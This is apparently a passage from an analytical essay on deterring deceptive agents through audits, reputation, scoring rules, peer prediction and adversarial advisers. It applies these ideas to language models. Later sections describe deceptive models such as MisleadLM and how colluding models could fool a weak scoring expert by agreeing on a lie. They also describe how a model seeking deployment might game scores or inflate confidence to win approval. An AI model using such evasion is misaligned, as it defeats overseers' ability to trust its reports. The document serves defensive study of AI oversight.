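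If the designer knows the agent's ability but not its bias, testing ability does not help, and any agent can claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues find that a single cap is again at least as good as any menu of permissions if the possible biases are not too large. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is about 0.78 and the expected loss is 0.033, compared with 0.050 without a cap and 0.031 if the designer knew the bias.

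### Future access as the penalty

In these examples the agent reports once and then acts. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to a continuing relationship, in which an agent's behaviour can affect its later permissions. The designer can then reward or punish the agent by granting or withholding future access, which gives the designer some power over an agent that cannot pay a fine.

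The seller's market shows how large this penalty can be. Suppose the buyer stops trading with any seller it catches lying. A seller with 100 more items to sell, half of them good, would lose 8 on each good one, or 400 in total. An audit rate of 8/408, or about 2%, is enough to keep it honest. With 10 items left, the seller has only 40 to lose, and the buyer has to audit 17% of the items described as good. With its last item, the seller has no future trade to lose, so without a fine the buyer has to audit that item for certain.

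## When the threat of punishment fails to deter

A buyer who promises to audit 20% of the items described as good has a reason to break the promise if the threat works. All of those items are then good, so the audits find no false descriptions and the buyer would save money by skipping them. A seller who foresees this has little reason to stay honest.

### Audits without a binding promise

Suppose the buyer can't commit. An audit costs 1. An exposed liar still gets only 2 for the item and pays a fine of 32, but the fine goes to a court, so exposing a lie saves the buyer only 10 − 2 = 8. If a share *q* of the items described as good are bad, an audit saves 8*q* on average, so it is worth its cost only if *q* is at least 1/8.

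In the equilibrium where trade continues, both sides randomise. The buyer audits 20% of the items described as good. At that rate, the seller earns 2 from a bad item whether or not it lies about the item. The seller describes one in seven bad items as good. Of every 14 items, 7 are good and 1 is a bad item described as good, so one in eight items described as good is bad. The buyer then does equally well whether or not it audits.

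| Per 100 items | Buyer can commit | Buyer cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "good" items audited | 20% | 20% |
| Bad items misdescribed | None | 1 in 7 |
| Buyer's gain | 90 | 43 |
| Seller's income after fines | 600 | 600 |

If an audit cost 5, as in an earlier example, a buyer who couldn't commit to auditing would never do it, because an audit would save only 4 on average even if the seller lied about every bad item. The seller would therefore lie every time, and the market would collapse as it did with talk alone.

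A larger fine doesn't reduce the lying. At a fine of 72, the buyer audits only 10% of the "good" items, but the seller still misdescribes one bad item in seven, because at that rate an audit is just worth its cost. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) proves the same result for police and speeding drivers. In equilibrium, a higher penalty doesn't change how often drivers speed, but police enforce the law less often. Rewarding drivers who obey the law has the same effect.

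The Robinson Crusoe fallacy, as Tsebelis calls it, is to treat a rational opponent as though it were the weather. He cites Becker's theory of crime as an example. He accepts that a higher penalty may deter drivers in the short run, but once the police notice fewer people speeding, they patrol less, and the speeding returns. He argues that this doesn't require sophisticated reasoning, since each side only has to keep switching to whatever has been working better. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) disputes how far the paradox extends, using evolutionary models of finite populations.

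Changing the buyer's incentives does reduce lying. If an audit cost 0.5, the seller would misdescribe only one bad item in 15. If audits still cost 1 but the buyer kept the fine, exposing a lie would be worth 40 to the buyer, and the rate would fall to one in 39. But a buyer who keeps the fines also has a reason to condemn honest sellers.

### Announcing the inspections

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) models an inspector that can announce its random strategy in advance. The inspector has the advantage of committing first because the inspected party has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word.

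*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Maschler's model to several violations. The inspector commits to the same inspection probabilities it would have used without commitment, but the other side now complies as long as inspections remain. Because the inspector would prefer not to inspect someone who is complying, it needs a randomising device the other side can verify, such as a roulette wheel.

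Deterrence also depends on how many inspections are available. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the gain from a successful one. The inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The other side complies until the inspection has taken place, then violates in every remaining period, so it commits 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75 violations on average. Always waiting until the third period would be worse for the inspector, because the other side could safely violate in the first two.

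*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares an enforcer who commits first with one who lets the offender move first and then adjusts enforcement to the actual level of offending. Which approach is better for the enforcer depends on how strongly each side responds to changes in the other's behaviour.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Game theorists use subgame perfection to rule out empty threats. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows them.

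Suppose the receiver in a single round of the ultimatum game threatens to refuse any offer below 0.4, and the sender offers 0.4. This is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. But it isn't subgame perfect, because if the sender offered 0.1 instead, the receiver would accept it rather than refuse and get nothing.

The ℵ-policy's threat to refuse every remaining offer fails the same test. In the 12th round, a receiver that cared only about money and was free to reconsider would accept an offer of 0.1 even after an alarm.

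### Reputation as a substitute for commitment

A defender that can't commit in advance to punishing deception may still build a reputation for doing so. Suppose it meets a long series of deceivers, each of whom plays once and knows how the defender treated the earlier ones. In any single encounter, punishing harms the defender more than it helps. Each deceiver cheats unless it thinks punishment is at least 50% likely. The deceivers initially think there is a 1% chance that the defender is a type that always punishes, however much doing so harms it.

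Even if deceivers think there is only a 1% chance that a defender always punishes, an ordinary defender can deter them by punishing every time. A deceiver cheats only if it thinks punishment is less than 50% likely, so by Bayes' rule each punishment more than doubles later deceivers' belief that the defender always punishes. After six punishments, that belief exceeds 64% and nobody cheats again. Six punishments are worth carrying out if the defender expects hundreds of encounters.

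Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a general version for a long-lived player who faces opponents that each play once. If the opponents give any positive probability to the type that always plays the best fixed action to commit to, a sufficiently patient player gets at least nearly the payoff from that commitment in every equilibrium. (The result needs some modification when the players do not move simultaneously.)

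Reputation can also work when everyone knows when the game will end. For example, a chain store could fight each new competitor by cutting its prices, at a loss to itself. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, so by working backwards it has no reason to fight any. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the store's type can reverse this conclusion. The store then fights early competitors to discourage later ones, though the effect weakens as the end approaches. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe the same effect for a firm that wants customers to believe in its quality.

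A reputation is harder to keep when others can't directly observe the behaviour behind it. A buyer's customers or suppliers can count its audits but can't see the probability it uses to choose them, so a buyer known for auditing 20% of items could quietly reduce the rate to 18%. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) proves that when others see a player's actions only imperfectly, the player can't permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium without the uncertainty about its type. A buyer's reputation for keeping to a promised audit rate is probably impermanent for the same reason.

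The threat of punishment may also fail to deter a patient opponent. A deceiver that plays only once will comply as soon as it expects punishment, but one that will meet the defender again may hold out, because complying now could affect how the defender treats it later. It may even accept several punishments to build a reputation for never giving in. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, lists having several long-run players as one of two ways the usual reputation result can fail.

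*Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games with Two Long-Run Players* (Evans and Thomas, 1997) finds that reputation favours the more patient player when each is slightly unsure of the other's strategy. If the less patient player is still patient enough, the more patient one gets approximately the highest payoff that leaves the other with at least the minimum it could guarantee itself. A deceiver more patient than the defender could therefore use reputation against it.

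### How much the future has to matter

Even a credible threat fails if the deceiver can gain more now than it would lose later. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under a grim trigger, both players betray forever after the first betrayal.

Let *δ* be the discount factor, so that a payoff in the next round is worth *δ* times as much as the same payoff now. It can represent impatience or the probability that the game continues. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while betraying brings 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if:

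3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If *δ* is the probability of another round, the game has to last at least two rounds on average. The threat is subgame perfect because neither player can gain by cooperating with one who always betrays. But both would do better if they could agree to start again, and the threat is less of a deterrent to a deceiver that expects forgiveness.

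Now suppose the deceiver has a single opportunity to gain 100 by betraying, while all other payoffs stay the same. The required discount factor rises to (100 − 3)/(100 − 1), or about 0.98, which corresponds to about 50 rounds on average. The defender may not be able to make the deceiver more patient, but it can sometimes limit how much it entrusts to the deceiver at once. At *δ* = 0.9, the deceiver loses 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 if future cooperation ends, so the threat can deter a betrayal that yields up to 3 + 18 = 21.

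These figures assume the defender notices a betrayal immediately. If it takes 10 rounds to notice, the deceiver collects 5 in each round before punishment starts. Cooperation then requires *δ*¹⁰ ≥ 0.5, so *δ* must be at least 0.93 even with the ordinary payoffs.

### The last round and the decisive betrayal

If both players know which round is the last, nothing can deter a betrayal in that round, so both betray whatever happened earlier. Betraying in the second-to-last round therefore can't make the last round any worse, so they betray there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An uncertain end avoids this problem, provided the chance of another round stays high enough. A small doubt about the players' types can also help, as it did for the chain store.

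A deceiver may be able to create its own last round by betraying in a way that leaves the defender unable to punish. Suppose a betrayal succeeds with probability *w* and then gives the deceiver 11 in every later round. If it fails, the defender punishes as before and the deceiver gets 1 per round. An extremely patient deceiver gives almost no weight to the immediate gain, so it compares two long-run payoffs per round: 3 if it cooperates and an expected 11*w* + (1 − *w*) if it betrays. It betrays if *w* is above 0.2.

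Raising the discount factor can't solve this problem, because a patient deceiver also puts a high value on winning. The defender has to make deception less likely to succeed, reduce the prize or make cooperation more valuable. Von Stengel's model allows for a similar danger by letting the rewards for successive violations differ. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft may be worth the most because it completes a bomb.

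### When the other side commits first

In Maschler's game, only the inspector can announce a strategy. If the deceiver can also commit, it may set the terms instead. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how a player can do this in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed strategy that remembers only the previous round. The strategy in the table guarantees that, in the long run, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds the punishment payoff of 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does.

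| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff minus 1 | Opponent's payoff minus 1 | First number minus 3 × second | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner calculates its probability of cooperating by taking its previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for betrayal, and adding 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, it cooperates with probability 1 − 4/26 = 22/26. In a long game, its average probability of cooperating in the next round must equal its average rate of cooperation, so the adjustments average zero, and so does the fourth column. This fixes the ratio at three to one whatever the opponent does.

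The opponent's best response is to cooperate every round. Both players then cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, and the extortioner betrays in the other 4. The opponent earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round, while the extortioner earns about 3.73. If the opponent always betrays, both end up earning 1 per round. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent, because the extortioner's score would be the same against some opponent that remembers only one round.

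An opponent that simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will probably drift towards full cooperation, as it did in all of Press and Dyson's simulations. An opponent that can model the extortioner can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both their scores, in the hope that the extortioner will reduce its demand. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not revise it, refusing achieves nothing, and an opponent that correctly predicts this does best to give in.

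A weaker player can use the same logic against a stronger one. A deceiver that models the defender well will see that bargaining is useless if the defender visibly can't change its strategy, but it will also detect a bluff if the defender only claims to be inflexible. The risk is that both sides commit before either sees what the other has done. If both players use the strategy in the table, each player's surplus above 1 must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1 instead of the 3 they could have got by cooperating.

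Press and Dyson also describe strategies that fix the opponent's long-run score at any level from 1 to 3. A defender can hold a deceiver to exactly 2 by cooperating with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/4 after the deceiver alone betrays, 1/2 after the defender alone betrays, and 1/4 after mutual betrayal. The deceiver then can't change its long-run score by changing its behaviour, so it has no reason to treat the defender well. If it always betrays, it gets 2 and the defender gets 0.75.

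Evidence on whether extortion works against people is mixed. When Hilbe and co-authors tested extortionate and generous strategies against human players, the results appeared to contradict the prediction that extortioners earn more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortioners did earn more, and suggests that players in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies, which include extortion, are unstable in evolving populations. Extortioners could do better by recognising one another, but only until their opponents evolved to counteract this.

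### Moves outside the designed game

All these calculations assume that the defender has listed every move the deceiver can make. In the D-Day game, the Germans' safe odds hold the Allies to an average of 0.2. Suppose the Allies can also land at a third beach, with the same payoffs as Normandy. If the Germans don't know about it, they never defend it, so the limit of 0.2 no longer holds and the Allies can win 1 every time by landing there. If the Germans do know about it, they can defend Calais half the time and each of the other beaches a quarter of the time, which holds the Allies to an average of 0.5.

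A penalty can fail in the same way. With a fine of 32, a lying seller who is caught loses 40, which is the fine plus the extra 8 for the item. Suppose an auditor will hide the lie for a bribe of 10, which the seller needs to pay only if an audit takes place. At an audit rate of 20%, the bribe costs 2 on average, while the lie brings in 8. The buyer would have to audit 80% of the "good" items to remove the profit. Raising the fine wouldn't help unless it also raised the price of the bribe, since the seller can bribe the auditor instead of paying the fine. The buyer could do more by making auditors harder to bribe, though collusion between those who report to the buyer raises further problems.

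A move that the model leaves out can also help the defender. Press and Dyson limit their claim to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player facing extortion can only cooperate or betray. If that player could leave and earn 2 per round elsewhere, it would refuse the 1.91 it gets from an extortioner that demands three times the player's surplus. By Press and Dyson's formula, the extortioner would have to lower its demand to about 2.67 times that surplus to keep the player in the game.

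## Scoring reports against the reports of other agents

A seller can profit from bribing an auditor because the auditor alone decides whether the seller lied. On a hard question, there may be no auditor, because nobody the defender trusts can work out the right answer. If several agents know something about the question, the defender can instead pay each of them according to how well its report fits the others' reports. These payments adapt an older method for rewarding forecasters.

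### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster maximises her expected payment only by reporting the probability she believes. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory from the 1950s to a full characterisation by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007.

The table gives the average result under three rules for a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The third rule uses that probability itself as the score.

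| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score | Probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

She does best by saying 70% under the first two rules, which are both strictly proper. The third rule rewards her for claiming to be certain, though it sounds just as reasonable.

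A proper scoring rule gives experts and ignorant forecasters alike a reason to report what they believe, whereas the tests in an earlier section were meant to tell the two apart. The rule needs an outcome to score reports against, so it can't help with questions whose answers the defender never learns.

### Using a peer's report as the outcome

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying an agent according to how well its report helps predict another agent's report. This method, called peer prediction, doesn't require knowing the right answer.

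Suppose two inspectors examine the same item, and each privately gets a yes or no signal about whether it is good. Each gets a yes half the time, and their signals agree 80% of the time. Both signals are then yes with probability 0.4, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the reported pair of signals and its probability under independence. Matching reports earn ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47, and different reports earn ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92.

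| First inspector | Second inspector | First inspector's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.19 |
| Reverses its answers | Honest | −0.64 |
| Always says yes | Honest | −0.22 |
| Reverses its answers | Reverses its answers | 0.19 |
| Always says yes | Always says yes | 0.47 |

Honesty is an equilibrium because the payment is in effect a logarithmic scoring rule. An inspector that reports yes is in effect forecasting an 80% chance that its peer will do the same. If the inspector saw a yes and its peer is honest, that forecast is correct, and a proper scoring rule pays the most on average for a correct forecast.

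A deceiver may also gain from the lie itself. An inspector that lies alone loses 0.83 points on average, so if lying about an item were worth 8 to it, the defender would have to pay at least 9.6 per point to keep the inspector honest.

The last two rows of the table show how the inspectors can cheat together. If both reverse their answers, they still agree 80% of the time, and a score that depends only on the reports can't detect the change. If both always say yes, each earns more than it would by being honest, and neither can gain by changing its answers if the other doesn't.

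This version also requires the defender to know how the signals are correlated. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids that requirement by asking each person for both an answer and a forecast of how others will answer. It pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 40% of people say yes when the group's average forecast was 30%, a yes earns ln(40/30) = 0.29. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest respondent expects her own answer to beat the group's forecast. Prelec's guarantee assumes an unlimited number of respondents, but later versions work with small groups.

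### A weak language model as the scorer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. They replace the known probabilities with the predictions of another language model, the expert, which can be much weaker than the models it scores. To score one participant's answer, called the source, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It picks another participant's answer as the target.
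2. The expert reads the question and gives a probability to the target answer.
3. The expert reads the source answer as well and gives a new probability to the target answer.
4. The source's score rises by the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The source earns ln 5 = 1.6 if reading its answer raises the probability of the target answer from 0.002 to 0.01, and loses 0.7 if reading it lowers the probability to 0.001. In practice, the expert reads about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions separately. It first sees three earlier questions with both students' answers, to learn how the answers are related.

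Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. Under this assumption, it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher average payoff. The proof works because the average score measures how much information two reports carry about each other, and participants can't increase that information by altering their private answers.

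In this version, two inspectors who always say yes earn 0 instead of 0.47, because in equilibrium the expert knows what they will say without reading either report. But reversing every answer destroys no information, so inspectors who both do it still earn 0.19. No equilibrium has a higher payoff than honesty, but others may match it.

The second theorem allows agents to have different priors, as long as the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least:

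(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*)

Here *ε* is the most an agent could gain by being the only one to lie, *δ* is the probability that the guarantee fails, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. *I*₀ limits how strongly one agent's answer can be related to another's, and *L*₀ limits how much the priors can differ. The theorem applies to a slightly different algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

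In the inspectors' example, *I*₀ is 0.92, and *L*₀ is 1.1 if any two agents' probabilities for the same answer differ by at most a factor of three. To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability, the defender would need about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts. The proof uses *ε*² instead of *ε*, which would make these numbers larger. If answers could be any text of up to 1,024 characters, the formula would require at least 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't explain why the method works with four participants and one expert. A powerful model and a tiny expert also seem unlikely to have priors from the same population.

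### Experiments with deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The expert that produced the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than retraining on grades from a judge, a language model that rates each answer, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

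Other experiments measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and tended to work better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror listening to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from the informant, so honest and dishonest testimony earn similar scores. If she can't, she has to rely on the testimony, and a lie does more damage to her predictions.

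The pattern is less regular for individual pairs of models. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, an honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on only 44%. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figure was 81%. A defender would therefore need to average over many questions and choose the expert carefully.

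Qiu and colleagues recommend testing possible experts on questions with known answers. That helps only if experts that do well on those questions also do well on the ones the defender can't check. The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

None of the deceivers devised their lies to beat the score. Some followed a prompt to give false but convincing answers, and others had learned to deceive in training. One of these, MisleadLM, learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback. The retraining experiment partly tested whether a model could learn to beat the score, but it used pairs of answers already ranked by the score, so the model could not search for answers that exploited the expert.

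A deceiver that understood the method would try to help the expert predict other participants' answers. If it expected its peers to share a mistake, it could probably score well by repeating it. Under the first theorem, an honest answer would be at least as useful, because an ideal expert could predict the others' mistakes from it, but a weak expert may be unable to do that.

### Agreeing on a lie

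Both theorems cover only a participant that lies alone. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues report experiments in which they told one, two or three of four participants to deceive.

| Deceivers among four participants | Expert with 7 billion parameters | Expert with 0.36 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| 2 | Deceptive answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
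| 3 | Deceptive answers score higher | Results vary |

With the smaller expert, a deceiver would generally have raised its score if it alone had switched to honesty, even when most of the others were deceptive. However, the deceivers in these experiments were each instructed to invent convincing falsehoods, without a shared plan. Participants that agreed on a systematic lie, such as reversing every answer, would be much harder for any expert to detect.

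People can coordinate without talking. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports an online experiment with more than 3,000 participants. In each round, a small group of players visited one of two houses, which gave out two kinds of sweets in different proportions. Each player privately received a sweet and told a clown which kind. The clown paid players according to how their claims compared. Players saw a summary of earlier claims but could not communicate.

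Under one payment rule, players who always named the same sweet would earn $1.20 or $1.50 per round, depending on the sweet, compared with an average of $0.91 for honesty. When payment rules favoured uninformative answers like this, most players learned to coordinate on them. The researchers also tried rules that removed the simplest such equilibria or made them pay less than honesty. Players stopped giving identical answers but did not become honest. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

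The game made lying unusually easy, because its story presented false claims as acceptable and honesty offered no advantage beyond the payments. Gao and colleagues therefore limit their warning to cases where being honest is about as hard as behaving strategically. They also cite a survey by John and co-authors in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when it used Prelec's truth serum.

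### Cheap shared signals

Several later mechanisms remove the reward for constant answers by comparing reports on many items. They reward agreement on the same item and subtract the agreement expected between reports on different items. If honest inspectors' reports match 80% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, they score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. Inspectors who always say yes match every time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

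*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows how agents can get around this. Suppose students grade one another's essays, and half the essays are long. Students who call every long essay good and every short one bad agree on all shared essays and on half of unrelated ones. Without reading anything, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the score of honest graders who agree 80% of the time.

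The paper proves that the problem is unavoidable for any mechanism that relies only on the agents' reports, without prior information about how their signals are distributed. Such a mechanism cannot distinguish the signal it is meant to elicit from some other signal the agents share, so it can't guarantee that honest reporting always pays every agent at least as much as any other equilibrium.

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem avoids this objection by assuming that each report depends only on the agent's private answer. Capable language models could break that assumption by basing their answers on a property of the question that they can compute but the expert can't. Once the expert had learned that the models' yes/no answers always matched, each model would score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.19 for honesty in the inspectors' example. A weak expert would be easier to exploit this way, even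 though weak experts did well against deceivers that did not coordinate.

Occasional checks by a trusted grader can restore honesty. Suppose a student spends effort worth 1 to read an essay, and the teacher pays 20 times the agreement score. A teaching assistant grades a random share *q* of the essays and agrees with honest students 80% of the time. Length is unrelated to quality, so students who grade by length earn 0 on average when the assistant checks them.

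If the teacher pays a fixed amount for unchecked essays, reading raises a student's expected pay by 20 × 0.3 × *q*. This covers the effort if *q*, the share of essays the assistant checks, is at least 17%. If the teacher uses peer scores for the unchecked essays, students who all grade by length earn 10 on each one, while honest students earn 6. Honesty is then the more profitable equilibrium only if the assistant checks at least half of all essays.

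The 2016 paper generalises this result by proving that peer prediction needs more trusted checks than the simpler scheme under a certain condition, which held for every applicable mechanism its authors knew of. The simpler scheme also makes honesty the best choice whatever the other students do, so they gain nothing by colluding. But it is a random audit, so it works only if somebody can reliably judge at least some of the answers.

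### When a report also decides approval

A scoring rule can also fail because the agent cares about what the defender does with its report. Suppose an agent tells the defender how likely its proposed action is to succeed, and the defender approves the action if the reported chance is at least 80%. The defender later gives the agent a Brier penalty. If the true chance is *p*, reporting *r* instead adds (*r* − *p*)² to the expected penalty.

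If approval is worth 0.01 to the agent, it will exaggerate by up to 0.1, since 0.1² = 0.01. The defender therefore approves actions with a true chance as low as 70%. The defender can correct for this by raising the threshold from 80% to 90%, so that only agents with a true chance of at least 80% find it worthwhile to claim 90%. The defender then approves the right actions, although some reports are still exaggerated.

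If approval is worth 0.09, agents will exaggerate by up to 30 percentage points, so even a threshold of 100% would let through actions with a 70% chance of success. The defender would need to make the penalty at least 2.25 times as large for any threshold to separate the actions correctly.

Lovén and colleagues describe this conflict as part of a trilemma. If some of the most helpful actions fall below the approval threshold, an agent can't always do all three: choose the most helpful action, report its exact confidence and get approval. Inflated reports are also slow to detect. By the paper's formula, about 600 observations are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of 5%.

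One solution is to enforce a rule that sends doubtful tasks to a trusted delegate. Another is to get the confidence report from a separate critic that gains nothing if the action is approved. The critic must have as much information about the action's chances of success as the agent does, and the two must not collude.

Peer scores could create a similar conflict if a developer used them to choose which model to deploy. A model with the goal of being deployed would have more reason to maximise its chance of getting the top score than to maximise its average score. Lovén and colleagues cite work by Witkowski and co-authors on forecasting competitions, where rewarding only the winner leads forecasters to make overly extreme predictions.

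### Using peers to reveal an agent's type

Bergemann and colleagues, whose single-agent theory appears in the section on audits, also use peer scores to learn about agents' preferences and abilities. In their example, each of two agents has type H or L. Half the time both are H, and the other half exactly one is. The designer wants both agents to take a bold action when both are H and a cautious one otherwise. Each agent always prefers the bold action, which is worth 1 to it.

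An H agent thinks its peer is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent knows that its peer is H. The designer asks both agents for their types, treats each report as a forecast of the peer's type, and scores the forecast with a quadratic rule related to the Brier score. The table gives an agent's average score when its peer is honest.

| True type | Reports H | Reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
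| L | 7/9 | 1 |

Either type loses 2/9 by lying. The designer also subtracts 1 from the reward for an authorised bold action, so the agent gains nothing from taking it, and imposes an unlimited penalty for disobeying. Honesty and obedience are then an equilibrium.

The method builds on 1988 work by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who showed that an auctioneer can exploit correlation between bidders' private values. The method can implement any behaviour the agents are capable of if different types of agent have different beliefs about their peers and the designer knows those beliefs. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the designer does not need to know these beliefs because the expert supplies the predictions.

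The rewards may have to be very large. If a lie were worth 8 to an agent, the designer would have to multiply the scores in the table by 36. If the two types' estimates of the chance that a peer is H differed by only one percentage point, the multiplier would be 40,000. Bergemann and colleagues, who present their result as a benchmark, assume that the designer gives up nothing by granting rewards and can make them as large as necessary. That may be reasonable for numbers used in training but not for money or permissions.

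The agents in the example can also settle on an uninformative equilibrium. If the first always reports H and the second always reports L, the first earns 1/9 and would get −1 by switching. The second earns 1 and would get 7/9 by switching. The designer then orders the cautious action every time, which is wrong half the time.

Even without collusion, peer scores can't distinguish types that have the same beliefs about their peers. A deceptive model might expect deception from its peers more often than an honest model would, and the designer could then use the scores to help tell the two apart.

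## Setting capable agents against one another

Peer scores reward agents for agreeing, so agents can gain by agreeing on a lie. A defender can instead consult agents whose interests conflict, so that each gains by exposing the other's lies. The defender can be less capable than the agents, as long as it can recognise a good objection.

### Advisers who can prove what they say

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assume that the parties can withhold hard evidence but not forge it.

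Under this assumption, a sceptical buyer may need only one adviser, the seller. Suppose an item is worth a whole number from 0 to 10, and the seller can prove any true statement about its value, such as "at least 5". The buyer pays the lowest value the proof allows. A seller whose item is worth 7 gets only 5 if he proves that it is worth at least 5, so he proves that it is worth 7. This works only if the buyer knows that the seller wants a high price and knows what he can prove. If sellers could never prove more than "at least 5", the buyer would underpay for every item worth more than 5.

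A naive buyer might instead pay the middle of the proven range. A seller with an item worth 6 would then prove "at least 6" and collect 8. But an adviser who gains from a low price would then prove that the item is worth exactly 6. At any wrong price, either the seller or this adviser does worse than at the true price, and whoever does worse can prove the true value. The buyer therefore pays the right price without needing to know which of them wants a high price and which wants a low one.

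Competition can make up for the buyer's lack of sophistication in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition alone does not generally protect an unsophisticated or badly informed decision maker. If both advisers wanted a high price, for example, the naive buyer would still pay 8.

### Advisers who can prove nothing

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) studies two experts who know the facts but can't prove them. Each expert wants a decision other than the one the decision maker would choose.

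Suppose the decision is a single number, such as a budget, and both experts want it too high. If the decision maker follows the lower of their two recommendations, honesty is an equilibrium, because an expert who exaggerates alone changes nothing and one who understates gets an even smaller budget. But the experts gain if they exaggerate together. Battaglini also shows that when the decision is a single number, no equilibrium with honest reports survives even a tiny chance that an expert is mistaken about the facts. This is true whether the experts' biases agree or conflict.

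Honesty is much easier to obtain when the decision maker has two numbers to set instead of one. Suppose the numbers are budgets for roads and schools. One expert wants too much for roads but is unbiased about schools, and the other wants too much for schools but is unbiased about roads. The decision maker can get honest advice by asking each expert only about the budget on which that expert is unbiased.

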